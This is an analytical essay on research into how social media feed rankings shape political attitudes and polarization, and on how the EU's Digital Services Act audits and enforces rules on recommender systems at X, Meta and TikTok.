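*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason for the null result. The researchers worked without X's cooperation and paid 4,965 active American users to use either the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could test the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off. The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared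 with people who kept their original feed.

| | Switched the ranking on | Switched the ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

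Every change in the first column is statistically significant and none in the second is. Affective polarization didn't move in either direction.

The last row contains a possible explanation. The ranked feed had more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations made up 11 per cent of the ranked feed and 27 per cent of the chronological one. People who switched the ranking on began to follow some of the conservative activists it showed them. A chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, so people who switch the ranking off still see the accounts they found through it.

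An auditor who had run only the half of the experiment that turned X's ranking off would have concluded that the ranking had no political effect. Anyone who tests a feed by turning it off could make the same mistake, including a user who tries the chronological tab for a month.

The two halves involved different people, though. Those who started on the chronological feed had mostly chosen it, and people who choose their own settings may react differently. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits and got similar results, but they can't rule out differences they didn't measure. The asymmetry is hard to attribute to noise. Switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the political attitudes. If switching it off had undone this, the index should have fallen by about as much, but it rose by 0.02.

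Participants had to select their feed themselves, so they knew which one they had, and most reported their own compliance. Knowing could have influenced their answers, but it doesn't obviously explain why people viewed Volodymyr Zelensky less favorably only after switching in one direction. The result also dates from 2023, and X has since replaced its ranking system.

### Reordering posts without telling people how

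A chronological feed changes everything at once, whereas Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only exposure to hostile political posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model scored political posts on X for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these, and about one in ten posts in participants' feeds did.

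The experiment ran for ten days before the 2024 US election, with three days of normal use and seven of reordering. In one arm, with 727 people, the browser tool moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, who saw 91 per cent fewer of these posts than the control group. In the other arm, with 529 people, it added about 11 hostile posts a day. People who saw fewer hostile posts warmed to the other party by 2.1 degrees, and people who saw more cooled by 2.5. The researchers could detect such small changes with so few people because they had also asked everyone about their feelings towards the other party beforehand, which removes much of the variation between people. The ranges of uncertainty are still wide, from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first result.

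Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness in surveys inside the feed, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. Time on X and rates of liking and reposting did not change significantly.

Afterwards, 74 per cent of participants said that the browser tool hadn't affected their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. That figure includes the control groups, whose feeds the researchers hadn't reordered, so it doesn't measure how many people missed a real change. It does suggest that few people worked out what the experiment was about. A feed can apparently shift people's feelings about their opponents within a week without most of them noticing anything in particular.

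In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such effects last and extend beyond X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, from autumn 2024 to early 2025. Two rankings promoted constructive posts, and one of these also demoted toxic ones. Two others replaced political posts with ones that broke partisan stereotypes or that both parties' supporters would probably value. The fifth added news from reliable outlets with varied politics.

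Taken together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. The wider index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person with a new ranking would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person without one about 50.8 per cent of the time. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* concedes that the change is small, but argues that it is similar to earlier results. That similarity supports the finding better than the significance test does, because the researchers had registered ten main outcomes, and with ten independent outcomes there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass the usual threshold by luck.

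People spent about 20 seconds more a day on X and slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The ranking that added news reduced polarization most, by 0.044 standard deviations, but also worsened people's experiences most, by 0.068. An experiment can measure both effects, but someone still has to decide which matters more.

Stray and colleagues describe their participants as blinded, meaning that people didn't know which ranking they had, but all of them knew they had installed a research tool. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, only 3,739 completed the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates whichever ranking they had, so the comparison remains fair, but those who stayed may not resemble ordinary users. The tool also didn't change the feeds on their phones, where most people read them.

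### How European law divides the checking

Researchers can run these experiments only when they have money and volunteers. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires some checking and divides it among users, platforms, audit firms, regulators and researchers. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | What it requires | Who can check |
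|---|---|---|
| 25 | No interfaces that deceive or manipulate users | Users, courts and regulators |
| 27 | A plain explanation of a recommender's main parameters and of any options for changing them | Users, on platforms of any size apart from the smallest firms |
| 38 | At least one option per recommender without profiling, on very large platforms | Users |
| 34 and 35 | A yearly assessment of the risks a very large platform creates, and measures to reduce them | The platform first, then the European Commission |
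| 37 | A yearly independent audit at the platform's expense | Audit firms |
| 40 | Data for regulators and for researchers whom the authorities have vetted | Regulators and researchers |

Dividing the evaluation between users and auditors makes sense in principle, because a user can see whether an option without profiling exists but can't assess what a recommender does to public health or elections. Researchers with data can assess these effects, and Verfassungsblog (2023) describes their access as a further layer that auditors can also use. Bekavac and Mayer add that regulators may require a platform to explain the logic of its recommender. The law neither lists source code among the data researchers can request nor excludes it.

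But each layer relies on the ones below it. If a platform's own risk assessment is superficial and the auditor checks only whether the platform wrote one, the Commission learns little from the assessment or the audit.

### What the first audits actually tested

*From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compares how auditors checked compliance with Articles 27 and 38 in the first round of reports. Few auditors seem to have run the simplest test, which is to change a setting and see whether the recommendations change.

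| Platform | How the auditor checked the recommender options |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Compared the recommender's output before and after changing the options |
| Pinterest | Read documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
| Snap | Took a sample of recommenders and checked that the company had tested and approved them under its own policies |
| Facebook | Apparently worked from documents, including the company's description of its system and a sample of changes |
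| X | Planned substantive tests but could not carry them out for lack of resources |

Snap's auditor checked whether the company had followed its procedures, but a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still have a feed that doesn't respond to users. Even the YouTube test was weaker than Mozilla's experiment on the same platform, which measured how many unwanted videos each button prevented over time.

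The standards varied as much as the tests. The law says that options for changing a recommender must be "directly and easily accessible" but doesn't define the phrase, so the companies often defined it themselves. Pinterest's definition required a pop-up and one-click access, while Snap's required only that the tools be available to all users. Chapman also found little sign that auditors had used the platforms' own data, such as results from platform tests of how people use a new menu. Two platforms could therefore both pass even if users find the setting in seconds on one and never find it on the other.

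*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reached a similar view of the wider reports. It found that auditors were reluctant to interpret the law or assess systemic risks in depth, especially risks from recommender systems.

### What courts and regulators have enforced

A Dutch case shows that a simple check can lead to a court order. Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed without profiling, but the profiled feed came back after a user closed the app or moved to another part of it. In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in favour of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, and ordered Meta to make the choice last, with a penalty for each day of delay. Meta said it would appeal. Any user could have found this fault by closing the app and reopening it, but most would have taken it for a nuisance, and it took an organisation with lawyers to get the court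 order.

The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, also concerned matters that outsiders could largely observe. The Commission objected that anyone could buy X's blue badge, although it looked like proof of identity. It also found that X's public archive of adverts was inadequate and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data. None of the three grounds concerned how X ranks posts. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's handling of the wider risks was still under investigation.

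The proceedings against TikTok concern the recommender more directly. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that the app's addictive design broke the DSA. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission argued infinite scroll could put people into an "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

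Preliminary findings on the protection of minors followed in July, and a further set on 6 November. The November findings concern "rabbit holes", in which a person who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. The Commission believes that TikTok's ranking gives more weight to viewing time than to a press of "not interested", according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. Users can barely test this, because someone who pressed the button and kept getting the same videos could only have guessed at the reason. The Commission suggests that TikTok should stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what people say they want and test the algorithm regularly.

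Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the case rests on Articles 34 and 35 and has implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. The findings are not final, and TikTok can still respond. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Outside researchers had raised the same concern three years earlier. Dittmer (2026) writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that the findings closely echo two studies by Amnesty International, the first of which appeared in 2023.

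Article 25 doesn't apply to practices that older consumer or data protection law already covers. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed updating that consumer law with the Digital Fairness Act. The proposal would ban dark patterns such as fake countdowns and false claims that a product is nearly sold out. It would also let people turn off endless scrolling and autoplay, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of its ideas but question its scope and coherence. The Act doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

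### Secrets and gaming

Platforms object that auditors could expose trade secrets. The law can meet much of this objection by letting auditors and vetted researchers see material that they may not publish, but readers then can't check the conclusions. For example, TikTok's first audit report blacks out the definition of "directly and easily accessible". It is hard to see why a standard for how easily users can find a menu should be a trade secret, even if a ranking model may be one.

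The risk that spammers will game published rules is a better reason for some secrecy, but platforms can also game audits. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test, and a platform that detected an auditor's scripted accounts could show them a tamer feed. Auditors can guard against this by comparing those accounts' feeds with data donated by people who behave similarly, but only if platforms give researchers access, which is in dispute. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* reports that the Commission issued preliminary findings in October 2025 on TikTok's treatment of researchers.

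### Who checks the auditors

Platforms choose and pay the firms that audit them, so they can replace an auditor that criticizes them. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. X hired another firm, FTI Consulting, which became the only auditor to give negative opinions on how a platform managed its risks. FTI found, among other problems, that X had not properly assessed the influence of its recommender. Albert recounts that X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO.

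BDO gave no opinion on the matters under investigation. It followed guidance from an industry group, whose members also include EY, Deloitte and KPMG, because the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. The same practice had left Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress without opinions on some of their risk duties in the first round. As a result, auditors provide the least information about the platforms regulators suspect most. X could reasonably argue that the law was unsettled and that companies may change auditors, and nothing proves that it dismissed FTI for its candour. But other firms will have noticed that the dismissal followed a candid audit.

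An experiment with factory pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that a different arrangement can work. Normally, each factory picked and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported pollution far more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The risks of a feed are harder to measure than smoke, so for recommender systems, rechecking the auditors' work might be harder than changing how they are paid.

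For users, an audit is another credence good, like a car repair that may not have been necessary. How informative a pass is depends on how often auditors fail bad platforms. Suppose half of all platforms manage their risks properly. If an auditor passes 95 per cent of the good ones and 90 per cent of the bad ones, a pass raises the chance that a platform is good from 50 to 51 per cent. If the auditor passes only 20 per cent of the bad ones, a pass raises it to 83 per cent. In the first round, X was the only platform to receive any negative opinion on its risk duties, and an outsider can't tell whether the others deserved their passes.

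A user can't repeat an audit, but the reports are public, and she can check them for signs of a serious audit. The most useful sign is that the auditor changed a setting and recorded what happened to the feed. She can also compare the audit with work by people the platform doesn't pay, such as the Mozilla volunteers or Bits of Freedom. If an auditor reports that a setting works but her own choice is gone by the next morning, she has good reason to trust what she saw over the report.
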